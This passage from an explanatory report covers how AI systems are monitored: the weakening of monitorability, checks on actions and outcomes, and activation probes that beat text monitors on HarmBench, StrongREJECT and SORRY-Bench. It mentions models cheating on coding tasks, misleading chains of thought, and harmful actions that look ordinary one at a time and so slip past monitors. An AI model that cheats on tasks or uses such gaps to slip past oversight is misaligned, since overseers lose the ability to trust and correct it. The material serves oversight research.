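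The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion from its own work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. AISI's work matters because most of the other evidence on Astra comes from its developer.

### Evidence besides the text

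An overseer who can't rely on the model's reasoning can still check its actions. A command that deletes a database or contacts a forbidden server is visible whatever the model wrote beforehand, and a developer can require approval for it. But many harmful actions look ordinary one at a time, which probably helps explain why monitors given only actions did much worse in Guan and colleagues' tests.

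Outcomes are often better evidence, if someone can check them independently. Anwar and colleagues detected cheating in the coding tasks with tests the model had never seen, so a misleading chain of thought couldn't affect the result. Such checks usually happen after the model has acted, which is too late if the action can't be undone. It may also take hundreds of attempts to reveal a failure that occurs at random.

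Developers can also examine activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the model's behaviour from these numbers. Anwar and colleagues trained probes on activations from partway through the reasoning to predict whether the response would be safe. The table compares the probes' balanced accuracy with that of the better of two monitors that read the text. Guessing would score 50%.

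| Benchmark | Text monitor, before training | Probe, before training | Text monitor, after training | Probe, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 74.1% | 73.4% | 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 73.6% |

The probes did better on every benchmark, so the activations contained information about the response that the monitors didn't get from the text. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they learned from labelled examples and the monitors only received a prompt. Training for informative reasoning also improved the probes' results, though the training rewarded only the text.

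Reactive systems have activations too, so deliberation has no special advantage here. A probe for a driving network could check for signs that the network hasn't recognised a pedestrian. But the probe's designers would have to anticipate that failure and collect examples of it, whereas a person or model reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody anticipated.
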